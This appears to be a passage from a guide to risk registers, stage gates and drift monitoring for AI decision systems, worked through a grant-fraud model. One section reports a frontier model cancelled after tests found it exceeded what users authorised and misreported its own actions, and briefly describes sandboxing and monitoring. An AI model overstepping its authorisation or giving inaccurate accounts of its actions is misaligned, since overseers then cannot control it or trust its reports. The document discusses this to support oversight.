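Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation has said in advance it will accept. The UK Government gives five levels for each category of risk: averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager. It recommends that a department's board approve them. The levels are described in words, so the department has to decide what score each one allows. For example, it might accept fairness risks scoring up to 4 and financial risks scoring up to 12.

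If a risk exceeds the risk appetite, the team chooses how to treat it. The team can avoid the risk, perhaps by dropping the model, or limit it with a safeguard such as a deadline for checks. It can also transfer some responsibility to someone better placed to manage the risk, or accept the risk if it is within the organisation's tolerance.

Transferring a risk needs particular care in an ethical register. An insurance policy or a supplier's indemnity might cover the agency's costs, but an applicant's payment would still be late. One of the toolkit's suggestions for poor accuracy is to tell users that they rely on the system's output at their own risk. The grant model's users are the staff who check applications. The warning might make them more careful, but it could also leave a junior employee blamed for a bad model.

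### Three entries for the grant model

The agency's team uses the toolkit's scales for the following entries.

| Field | Unequal wrong flags | Long checks | Stolen fraud scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Fairness | People and the environment | Security |
| Cause | Staff checked second-language applicants more often in the past, and the system records translated documents as incomplete | Staff have to wait for interpreters, and checks have no deadline | Staff receive a file of every applicant's name, address and fraud score by email |
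| Event | The model flags honest second-language applicants at more than 1.25 times the rate for everyone else | A check takes more than four weeks | Someone outside the agency obtains the file |
| Consequence | 1,176 honest second-language applicants a year wait for their money, 392 more than in a random draw | About six honest second-language applicants a year get eviction notices | Strangers learn the addresses of 40,000 people, some of whom may be hiding from a violent partner |
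| Likelihood | 5 (the draft model already does this) | 5 (at least one eviction notice a year is almost certain) | 1 (about 4% a year) |
| Impact | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Score | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Owner | Data manager | Head of payments | Head of security |
| Treatment | Limit: correct the records, retrain the model and test both rates | Limit: set a deadline of ten working days, and pay half the grant if a check overruns | Limit: stop sending the file, and show staff one application at a time without its score |
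| Residual risk | Unknown until the team tests the retrained model | Likelihood 2, impact 5, score 10, after a three-month trial | Likelihood 1 (about 0.4% a year), impact 5, score 5 |
| Status | Open; test due before the next gate | Open; trial complete, deadline not yet in force for all checks | Open; new screen in development |

The toolkit defines a risk as "a potential future event", which does not quite fit the first entry because testing has already found the unequal wrong flags. The agency can still give them a likelihood of 5, but it should treat them as a defect to correct rather than a chance it is taking.

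The first two entries have the same score, although one describes 1,176 late payments and the other about six eviction notices. In the third, the treatment cuts the likelihood by nine-tenths, but the score stays at 5 because 4% was already in the lowest band. A manager who judged treatments by how much they lowered the score would see no reason to pay for this one.

### Testing the scores

Multiplied scores can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the theft of the file would cost the agency £10 million in compensation, at £250 per applicant, and the other risk is that interpreters cost £50,000 more than planned.

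| | Stolen fraud scores | Interpreter overspend |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 4% (level 1) | 55% (level 4) |
| Loss | £10 million (level 5) | £50,000 (level 2) |
| Score | 5 | 8 |
| Expected loss | £400,000 | £27,500 |

The overspend has the higher score, but the expected loss from the theft is more than 14 times as large. Both losses are invented but fit the toolkit's bands. The scores would rank the two risks in the wrong order for any theft loss in level 5, because a 4% chance of losing more than £1 million is an expected loss of more than £40,000.

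The error arises because equal steps in score represent unequal steps in loss. Multiplying the scores counts a level 5 loss as two and a half times as large as a level 2 loss, when it is at least 20 times as large.

Wide bands cause a different error. Likelihoods of 21% and 49% are both level 3, so two risks of losing £100,000 would both score 9, even though their expected losses are £21,000 and £49,000. If the second likelihood rose to 51%, the score would jump to 12, although the expected loss would increase by only £2,000.

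### Whether to keep the risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid that scores a risk by combining a likelihood level with an impact level. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these grids and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox also argued that an organisation can't use the categories to divide money effectively between risk treatments.

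The errors are worst when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier risks tend to be less harmful. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that ranking such risks at random can be better than using the matrix. Many AI projects probably have risks of this kind, with frequent small mistakes and rare disasters.

The problem is worse when people use only part of the scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of scoring methods, in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If this held independently for likelihood and impact, 56% of a register's entries would score 9, 12 or 16, so the scores would do little to distinguish those risks.

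Adding factors to a risk score does not necessarily improve it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined one AI company's formula, which multiplies frequency by measures of duration, speed, detectability and predictability to produce a score from 1 to 64.

The 2025 evaluation gave the company no marks for a precisely defined method because it was unclear how the company had scored each factor.

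*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. The grant agency could do this for wrong flags, because it has test data. For eviction notices, it could give a range of 1 to 12 a year, which is more informative than a score of 25. But it would struggle to quantify the harm to someone it wrongly suspects of fraud.

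Defenders of matrices see them mainly as an aid to discussion. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the matrix as a way to screen risks and decide which to treat first. *AI Mismatches* (2025) uses seven 3-by-3 matrices before development starts, on subjects such as data quality, the consequences of errors and unequal performance between groups. Technical, ethical and design specialists discuss where a proposed system belongs on each one. If they place it in a red area, the gap between its required and likely performance may be too large, and they can change the proposal.

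This defence is reasonable as long as the people who use the score took part in the discussion. On a dashboard, senior managers may see only that one risk is an 8 and another is a 5. Cox concluded that organisations should use matrices with caution and carefully explain the judgements behind them.

Better labels may help too. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people. Matrices were not always better than plain text at communicating risk. When the scales were nonlinear, people understood a matrix better if its labels rose geometrically (1, 5, 25, 125, 625). If the grant agency used those numbers for impact and kept 1 to 5 for likelihood, the theft would score 625 and the overspend 20, which would at least rank them correctly.

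### Whether raters agree

A score is also of little use if it depends on who assigns it. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied how people rate the hazards of public leisure activities. Different assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazard, and the ratings still varied widely after long reflection. Ball and Watt attribute the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews, which training in using a matrix is unlikely to change.

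Studies of workplace safety have had mixed results on whether raters agree. In *Reliability and agreement during the Rapid Entire Body Assessment*, raters scored the risk from workers' postures in videos. Agreement on the final risk level was poor, at 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But each rater chose which moment of the video to score, so some were probably scoring different postures. *A hazardous substance exposure prevention rating method for intervention needs assessment* had better results for chemical hazards in 36 work areas, with raters giving the same summary score 78% of the time.

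In the AI brainstorming study, agreement between raters, measured by Kendall's W, was between 0.69 and 0.85. This is encouraging, but Kendall's W only measures whether raters rank items in the same order. If one rater scored every risk two points higher than another, their agreement could still be perfect, although they would disagree about which risks exceeded the organisation's risk appetite.

The grant agency can reduce these problems by agreeing on the exact event before anyone scores it. Each person should then score it alone, before the group discusses the scores. If the data manager gives a late payment an impact of 2 and an adviser from a charity gives it 5, an average of 3.5 would represent neither view. The register should keep both scores and the reasons for them, because the adviser may know what happens to people who miss a month's rent.

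### Limits that no score can override

Adding up harms and benefits creates an ethical problem even when the scores are accurate and everyone agrees on them, because a large enough benefit can offset a violation of someone's rights. Suppose the agency saves £2,000 for each fraud it catches and values each delay to an honest applicant at £50. The model catches 400 more frauds than a random draw, which is worth £800,000. The 392 extra delays for second-language applicants cost £19,600. Even if all 3,520 honest people whom the model delays had applied in a second language, the cost would be only £176,000. The benefit would exceed the cost however unfairly the model distributed the delays.

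A low probability can have the same effect. Suppose each honest applicant whom the model flags has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the grant after a false accusation of fraud. If the team scores the chance for each person, the likelihood is level 1 and the total can't exceed 5. The agency might then accept the risk, even though three or four honest applicants a year would lose their grants.

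The toolkit permits this kind of trade where it describes an "eager" appetite for fairness risks. A department at that level would take on projects with a high risk of unfair discrimination "where exceptional benefits could be realised", provided it took steps to minimise the risk. Those benefits need not go to the people who suffer the discrimination.

The agency cannot refuse all such trades, because every option could wrong someone. A random draw would delay 3,920 honest people, and checking nobody would let all 800 frauds succeed, leaving less money for honest applicants. The toolkit's "averse" level, zero appetite for any project that may affect people's rights, would rule out the grant model and probably most systems that help make decisions about people.

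A more practical answer is to set a few specific limits that no score can override. The agency decides on them before it sees the test results and records them in the register separately from the scores.

| Limit | Latest evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong-flag rate for second-language applicants is at most 1.25 times the rate for everyone else | 2.0 times, in the draft model's test | No |
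| If a check takes more than ten working days, the applicant receives half the grant | Staff paid everyone on time in a three-month trial | Yes |
| Staff never refuse a grant because of the model's output alone | None; nobody has reviewed a sample of refusals | No |

A "no" in the last column prevents the launch, even if the risk has a low score or the model would save a lot of money. Missing evidence also counts as a "no". Scores then help the team decide which of the remaining risks to work on first. Each limit needs the name of the person who can change it, and any change should come with published reasons and a new consultation with the people the limit protects.

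One weakness of limits is that a team may aim to meet them exactly. The adjusted model from the consultation has a ratio just under the limit of 1.25, and it would fail if one more second-language applicant and one fewer of the others had to wait. If the true ratio is that close to the limit, chance alone would push the measured ratio above it in about half of all years. The agency should aim for a lower ratio, such as 1.15, to leave a margin.

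### Signs of a dead register

Some teams fill in a risk register to get approval and then stop using it. One sign of this is that the scores stay the same when the evidence changes. If a developer adds a new input to the grant model and the wrong-flag rates rise, the fairness entry should change that week. Another sign is that scores fall as soon as someone proposes a treatment, before anyone has tested it.

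The entries may also show this. Treatments such as "monitor" or "raise awareness" have no date or measurable result. One manager owns almost every risk, or a risk's owner left months ago. Yes/no answers have no evidence attached, and most scores are 9, 12 or 16.

A register may look tidy because the team has left out disputed risks. *The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies* followed a mega-project over a long period. The risk management framework and the consultants who applied it helped determine which uncertainties counted as risks, and some dropped off the accepted list after people disagreed about them. In an ethical register, the disputed risks may be the most important. If applicants say the model is unfair and the data manager disagrees, the entry should stay open and record both views.

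A reviewer can check whether a register is in use by picking five recent decisions about the project and looking for the entries that influenced them. The reviewer can also pick five entries and ask each owner what they have done about the risk since the last gate, since an owner who has to look up the risk has probably done nothing about it.

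## Placing the gates and deciding at them

In 2011 researchers on SPICE, a British geoengineering project, wanted to raise a balloon one kilometre into the air and spray a little water from an attached hose. They were studying whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and the balloon was a small-scale test of a way to deliver them. The project had already passed an ordinary ethical review, and its physical risk was negligible, according to Macnaghten (2023) in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*. The public bodies that funded SPICE still required the test to pass a gate, because it would have been Britain's first field trial of a technology that might one day change the climate for everyone.

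### The SPICE gate

Phil Macnaghten, a social scientist, chaired the panel, which also included engineers, atmospheric scientists and an adviser to an environmental group. In June 2011 the panel judged the test against five criteria. *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering* (Stelzer, 2020) quotes them in full. The last column of the table draws on the University of Durham's *Governing science and technology responsibly*.

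| Criterion | Finding | What the panel asked for |
|---|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks, which are acceptable | Met | |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Met | |
| The team will explain the nature and purpose of SPICE clearly to everyone concerned | More work needed | A communications plan to inform public debate |
| The team has described future uses and their effects, and will review them as new information appears | More work needed | A review of the risks and uncertainties of reflecting sunlight |
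| The team has ways to find out what the public and stakeholders think of those uses | More work needed | Broader consultation with stakeholders |

If the panel had looked only at safety and legality, the test would have gone ahead. All three shortfalls concerned what the test might lead to and who had a say in it.

The panel did not refuse permission. Macnaghten lists the last three criteria as "passed pending", which leaves it unclear whether a team may carry on while it does the extra work. In September 2011 the SPICE team announced that the test would take place within a few months. About 50 campaign groups demanded that it be cancelled, and the main funder postponed it so that the team could do what the panel had asked. Then it emerged that a scientist on the project had applied for a patent on a similar technology. The test was withdrawn in May 2012 after talks between the funders and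 the team.

Accounts of the reason differ. The University of Durham, where Macnaghten worked, credits the framework behind the five criteria, but it wrote its account for a national assessment that rewards universities for influence outside academia. Stelzer puts more weight on the patent, and also argues that public participation set the research back. He prefers expert ethical assessment while such technologies are at an early stage. Durham's chronology counts against part of that argument, because the campaign groups wrote their letter before the funder paused the test for more consultation.

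None of the five criteria covered whether anyone on the project stood to profit from it. The review of an AI project could easily have the same gap and miss, for example, that the person who tests a model owns shares in the company that supplies it.

### When to hold a gate

One of Macnaghten's lessons for funders was that "it is critically a question of timing". The underlying problem is called Collingridge's dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Early in a technology's development, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well. Later they can see the effects, but by then they have invested money in the technology, and habits and other systems depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

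The grant agency faces this dilemma. Before development starts, it can change its definition of fraud in one meeting, but nobody knows yet that the model will wrongly flag 15.0% of honest second-language applicants. After a year of use, the agency will know the exact figure, but the staff who used to choose which applications to check may have moved to other jobs, and a manager may have promised the savings to someone else.

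Reviewers have little evidence early in a project, but some decisions become hard to change later. No single review date avoids both problems, so a project needs several gates that cover different questions. The early gates should cover the decisions that will become hard to change, such as the system's purpose, the outcome it predicts and the terms of the contract. The later gates can cover measured effects.

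Each gate should come just before a commitment that would be hard to reverse. For the grant agency, these include paying clerks to label old records, signing a contract with a supplier and letting the model affect a real applicant. A gate held a week after the agency signs the contract loses most of its value, however good the panel is.

The agency can also make late changes easier by keeping its old selection procedure in working order for the first year, so that it can withdraw the model in a day.

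### Evidence that review changes projects

Researchers have studied ethical review near the start of AI projects and near the end. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review comes near the start, since applicants must complete it before they receive grant money. They write about a page on their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. At least two panellists read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for dealing with it.

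Of the 41 proposals in the first year, six were for large grants and 35 were for smaller ones. The panel asked researchers to respond to its comments on all six large proposals and ten of the smaller ones. In 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, panellists raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

Researchers from 23 of those 35 projects answered a survey afterwards. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, report that 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their project (95% interval 37 to 77%). They also report that only four of 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change, though one of the four was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six expected the review to shape their work later. Another said the panel's advice might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

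By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), whose grants were the first it covered. This shows that a university can keep such a process going for years, but the figures include no new measure of how often it changes research.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied late review at ICLR, a large AI conference whose reviewers can flag papers for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, they followed flagged papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They found 446 that later reappeared in public and compared the old and new versions.

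| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some of the 76 papers with real changes had removed details that identified people, added safety tests or obtained approval from a research ethics board. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next conference's reviewers might never mention it.

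The 58% and 17% figures measure different things, so they don't show that early review works three times as well. The Stanford figure is the researchers' own opinion, and "influence" could mean anything from a new research question to a reworded paragraph. Some of them had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The ICLR figure counts changes that outsiders could see in a paper. The closest Stanford equivalent is the 25% of interviewees (four of 16) who named a concrete change. With so few people, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 7% to 52%, which includes 17%. Even this comparison is loose, because every ICLR paper had been flagged, while ten of the 15 Stanford projects in the interviews had passed without revision.

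The ICLR study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Of the 1,857 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, the researchers matched only 446 to a later version. If flags had ended just 100 of the other projects, 176 out of 546, or 32%, would have changed or stopped. Nobody knows the real number. The study could also overstate the effect of flags, since some of the 76 teams that changed their methods may have done so for reasons unrelated to ethics.

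Both groups of researchers still recommend review before a team collects its data. The dropped concessions suggest that gatekeepers should also keep control of something the team needs, such as money or access to real applicants, until the team has done what it promised. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit a paper. An organisation can do much the same by starting each gate meeting with the unmet conditions from the last one.

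### Five gates for an AI project

An AI project could have five gates, each with Cooper's four outcomes of go, kill, hold and recycle. The sequence below would suit the grant agency's system, and most of it would suit other systems that help make decisions about people.

| Gate | What a "go" allows | Evidence | Criteria | If the project falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Collecting data | The purpose, options without AI, the views of people affected, and the names of anyone who stands to profit | The model would do something that a simpler method can't, and the limits for later gates are in writing | Kill, or recycle with a different purpose |
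| Data | Training a model | The source of the records, the legal right to use them, known errors, and past treatment of each group | The records define the outcome fairly and include enough people from each group | Recycle to correct the records, or hold until missing ones arrive |
| Model | A silent run, in which the model scores current applications but nobody acts on the scores | Test results for each group on applications the developers have not seen, and the risk register | The model meets every limit that the team can test at this point | Recycle to retrain the model, or kill after repeated failures |
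| Pilot | Use on a small number of people for a fixed time | Results of the silent run, staff training records and a test of the complaints procedure | The silent run agrees with the earlier test, and a named person can stop the model the same day | Hold until the safeguards work |
| Release | Use on everyone | Delays, refusals, complaints and appeals during the pilot | The system meets every limit in practice, and the residual risks are within the risk appetite | Extend the pilot, recycle or kill |

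A project is easiest to refuse at the problem gate, but the evidence is weakest there. The team should therefore write down its main assumptions and the gate at which it will test each one. The agency might assume, for instance, that staff can finish any check within ten working days.

At the data gate, the panel needs to know that the agency's records identify fraud only in applications that staff chose to check. If staff checked another 500 applications at random, they would find about ten frauds, perhaps two of them by second-language applicants. That is far too few to tell whether fraud rates differ between second-language applicants and others. The data manager should report that the question is open, rather than that the data showed no difference.

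A separate pilot gate is worthwhile because models can behave differently in real use than in tests. Results from Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare-fraud model contradicted earlier tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

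### Three kinds of gate at every stage

*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes a more automated system with three kinds of gate. A metric gate tests numbers such as accuracy, fairness or the rate of toxic output. A governance gate covers legal rights, consent, documents and human approval. An "eco gate" sets a budget for carbon emissions and water use. All three apply at each of four stages (data, training, deployment and monitoring), making 12 gates.

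Software runs the gates whenever developers try to advance a new version. It compares the version's results with thresholds, returns "pass", "block" or "throttle" (which limits use of the system), and stores a signed record of the decision and the evidence. For example, if a model's fairness gets worse, the software blocks the version and opens a repair ticket, and a human reviewer can approve release only after the model passes a new test. An accurate and fair model can still fail if running it would use too much energy.

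This would suit the tests that a team repeats on every version, since fatigue and launch deadlines don't affect software. It is less suited to questions such as whether the agency should predict fraud at all. The governance gates depend on people, and a small agency would struggle to staff them at four stages. Catapang acknowledges that the proposal assumes technical systems and procedures that small organisations may lack.

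The choice of measure also matters more than the automation. One of Catapang's example thresholds flags a model if the rates for two groups differ by more than 0.1. The draft grant model's wrong-flag rates are 15.0% and 7.5%, a difference of 0.075, so it would pass even though one rate is twice the other. When both rates are low, a limit on the difference can hide a large ratio. The proposal's worked example has a smaller problem. Its chatbot recommends refunds to 65% of one group and 55% of another, and the example treats this difference of exactly 0.10 as a failure, though the rule requires more than 0.1. A written criterion should specify whether a value exactly at the limit passes.

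Nobody has yet tested the proposal on a real project. It includes a plan for a test that would measure how often the gates block safe systems and how often they let risky ones through. Catapang fixed that plan in advance because an organisation could otherwise adjust its thresholds after seeing the results. Catapang also warns that organisations may choose permissive thresholds from the start.

### The grant model at its gate

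At the problem gate, the grant agency set a limit of 1.25 on the ratio of wrong-flag rates. At the model gate, the draft model's ratio was 2.0, so the panel chose "recycle" and sent it back with instructions to correct the records of translated documents and retrain the model.

For the second attempt, the agency used applications from a different year because the team had already seen how the draft failed on the first set. The table assumes the same number of honest people in each group in both years.

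| | Draft model | Reworked model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest second-language applicants picked | 1,176 (15.0%) | 784 (10.0%) |
| Other honest applicants picked | 2,344 (7.5%) | 2,736 (8.7%) |
| Frauds picked | 480 | 480 |
| Ratio of wrong-flag rates | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| Limit | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Decision | Recycle | Go to a silent run |

The panel should ask whether the reworked model could have passed by luck. With a full year of applications, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.06 to 1.24, so even the upper end is just within the limit. With three months of applications and the same rates, the interval would be 0.99 to 1.33, and the panel could not rule out a failure. A short pilot is therefore a poor way to check this ratio, and the agency should use the pilot mainly to learn what past records can't show.

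A "go" at this gate doesn't mean the agency can launch the model, because the agency still has no evidence on its limit for refusals based only on the model's output. Staff don't see the scores during a silent run, so this evidence has to come from the pilot, when a second person could review every refusal before the letter goes out.

### What the ratio leaves out

The reworked model moves delays from one group to the other without reducing the total of 3,520 a year. A much worse model could also pass, because wrong-flag rates of 40% and 35% have a ratio of only 1.14. The agency therefore needs a limit on the total number of delays as well.

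The ratio also counts a one-day delay the same as a ten-day one. Suppose a check takes eight working days with an interpreter and four without, and all second-language applicants need one. Averaged over all honest applicants in each group, the wait would be 0.80 days for second-language applicants and 0.35 for everyone else. Second-language applicants would wait 2.3 times as long on average, even though the model had passed its fairness test.

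An average can also hide a high error rate in a smaller group. Suppose 784 of the 7,840 honest second-language applicants share one language. If the model wrongly flagged 314 of them (40%) and 470 of the other 7,056 (6.7%), the overall rate would still be 10.0%.

The agency can't solve this by adding a pass mark for every language. If it tested 20 groups, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%. If a small group has a high rate, someone should look at the individual cases before the panel decides. The agency should reserve automatic failure for a few measures, chosen with applicants' help.

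The panel cannot use the wrong-flag rate to decide whether the purpose is acceptable. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that works equally well on everyone and helps an authoritarian state find dissidents. The grant agency's purpose is far more defensible, but an applicant might still object to being scored for suspicion. The panel has to consider that objection at the problem gate, because by the model gate almost all the evidence concerns how well the model works.

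### Why gatekeepers seldom refuse

Ethical gates rarely end projects. The Stanford panel eventually supported all 41 proposals in its first year, and the SPICE panel asked for more work but did not refuse any projects. OpenAI's safety committee can delay a model's release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site, the committee's chair testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for more information on many other occasions.

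A gate can be useful even if it rarely refuses a project. Teams may fix problems because they know they will face the gate, and Stanford's organisers see refusal as a last resort after trying to improve a project. But refusals can also be rare for worse reasons, most of which an organisation can address.

One is the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent on it. Suppose the grant agency has spent £300,000 on its model and needs another £40,000 to launch it. Refusal may feel like wasting £300,000, but that money is gone whatever the panel decides. The panel should compare the remaining £40,000 and the harm to applicants with the benefits still to come. It may help to leave past spending out of the panel's papers and ask whether the agency would use the model if another agency offered it for free.

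Deadlines have a similar effect. If reworking a model takes eight weeks and the plan allows two weeks between the model gate and the next stage, a "recycle" decision will delay the project by six weeks. The gatekeepers know this before they read the test results. A plan should leave time for at least one failed attempt, and nobody should announce a launch date until the model has passed.

A project is also much easier to approve if the criteria are not yet fixed when the results arrive. Someone who wanted to launch the draft grant model could point out that it delays 400 fewer honest people than a random draw, or that the two wrong-flag rates differ by only 7.5 percentage points. Both statements are true, and either could become the criterion if the agency had not already written down the ratio of 1.25. The agency should date its criteria and keep any earlier version in the record.

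Panels that want to avoid a refusal often approve a project with conditions. This is reasonable if the missing work is small, but the SPICE team announced its test while three of the five criteria still needed work. Each condition should have an owner, a date and a consequence. For example, the grant agency could withhold current applications from the model until the data manager has met the condition.

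### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. The model was supposed to do more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026).

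*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. Such failures are especially serious in a model that works with little supervision, because users depend on its reports to find out if it has overstepped.

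OpenAI divides its process at some of the same points as the five gates. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Before and during staff use, it tests whether a model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Public release requires further protection against misuse.

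For the most advanced models, even a review before staff use may come too late, because a model could cause harm during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* therefore argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls its guidelines early and says it aspires to develop these documents into full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use.

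The cancelled release shows that a company can reject its own product shortly before launch. But OpenAI both chose the tests and made the decision, and the public reports don't show whether it had fixed the pass mark before it saw the results. Refusing may also have been easier for OpenAI than it would be for the grant agency, because a company that regularly releases new models can wait for the next one, while the agency has only one model and has told its staff to expect it.

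Comparing a new system with its predecessor sets a standard that the team can't easily adjust afterwards, because the older system's results already exist. But this standard is only as demanding as the older system was good, so it should supplement a fixed limit. The grant agency could add a rule that no group of honest applicants may face more checks than in a random draw. The draft model would exceed that limit by 392 second-language applicants. The reworked model would pick 784 of them for checks, exactly the number expected in a random draw, so it would pass with no margin.

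## How a changing system outgrows its review

The grant agency's panel approved one model for one purpose, based on evidence from one year's applications. Any part of that approval can become outdated. The world may change while the model stays the same. The agency may retrain the model, or a supplier may replace a component of the system. Staff may find new uses for the results, and the agency may give an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) more memory, tools or permissions. Each kind of change affects different parts of the review, so a panel told only that "the system has changed" can't tell which parts to redo.

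| Change | Example at the grant agency | What becomes false first |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A new application form | Gate evidence, such as the measured wrong-flag rates |
| Retraining | The model learns from last year's checks | Gate evidence, because the panel saw tests of a different model |
| Supplier's update | A new version of a translation tool | Gate evidence and register scores, possibly without the agency's knowledge |
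| New use | The housing office asks for the fraud scores | The stated purpose, and then the list of people affected |
| More powers for an agent | An assistant that drafted letters may now send them | Register scores, and often the list of people affected |

### The world changes and the model does not

Drift can be a change in the data a system receives, or a change in the relation between the data and the correct answer. One event can cause both. On the grant agency's old form, almost everyone gave a landlord's phone number, and the few who left it out were more often fraudulent, so the model treats a blank as a sign of fraud. A new form makes the number optional. Blanks become more common and are no longer a sign of fraud. Second-language applicants leave the number out more often than others because the note explaining why it helps is only in English.

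| | At the gate | After the new form |
|---|---|---|
| Honest second-language applicants picked | 784 (10.0%) | 1,000 (12.8%) |
| Other honest applicants picked | 2,736 (8.7%) | 2,520 (8.0%) |
| Frauds picked | 480 | 480 |
| Ratio of wrong-flag rates | 1.15 | 1.59 |

The ratio is now well above the limit of 1.25. A manager who watched the totals would see nothing wrong, because the model still finds 480 frauds and delays 3,520 honest people.

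Hospitals provide the best recent evidence on drift, because they record both predictions and outcomes. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time. The study tracked two measures of quality, AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope compares predicted risks with actual ones. Its ideal value is 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme.

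| System | AUROC: before launch | AUROC: first six months | AUROC: later | Slope: before launch | Slope: first six months | Slope: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

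In systems A and B, the predicted risks were already unreliable within six months, although the ranking of patients had hardly changed. Where staff act on a fixed threshold, this produces too many alerts or too few. Calibration worsened mainly where inputs went missing or arrived late, for example when a laboratory result was still pending at the time of the prediction. Changes in the patients explained little. These associations come from a single organisation and don't prove the cause, but they suggest that a change in how data is recorded, such as a new form, can do as much damage as a change in the patient population.

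*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows a similar pattern. It tested a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 against six years of later emergency records. The model's average AUROC was slightly higher in those years (0.875) than in the training data (0.860), but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Part of that rise is expected, because models usually do well on the data they were trained on. Still, anyone who looked only at AUROC would have thought the model was improving.

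The grant agency uses the scores only to rank applications, and it checks the top 4,000. An error that raised every score equally would therefore do no harm, but one that raised only one group's scores would change who waits for their money, as the new form did.

The agency also has a harder problem than the hospitals. In Kopanitsa's study, the outcome for some systems took weeks to reach the records, which delayed any check on the predictions. The agency never learns the truth about the 36,000 applications its staff don't check.

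### Retraining on the model's own choices

Retraining is a common response to drift and can work well. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of use with real records. An unchanged model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its daily bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUROC in 2024 was 0.838 and the daily bed error was 1.78.

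But a hospital finds out whether each child needed a bed, whatever the model predicted. The grant agency confirms fraud only in cases the model flagged for staff to check, so each new version is trained on cases the previous version selected.

The arithmetic is easier to follow for a smaller agency that receives 1,000 applications a year, 200 of them from second-language applicants. In both groups, one application in ten is fraudulent, though the agency doesn't know this. Staff can make 100 checks. In this simplified example, the model decides only how many checks each group gets, and staff pick applications at random within each group.

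In the first year, the model copies staff who used to check second-language applicants too often. It assigns 40 checks to that group and 60 to everyone else, although a split by group size would be 20 and 80. Staff find four frauds in the first group and six in the second. The agency then retrains the model on records that count every unchecked application as honest. In those records, 2.0% of second-language applications are fraudulent (4 of 200), compared with 0.75% of the others (6 of 800).

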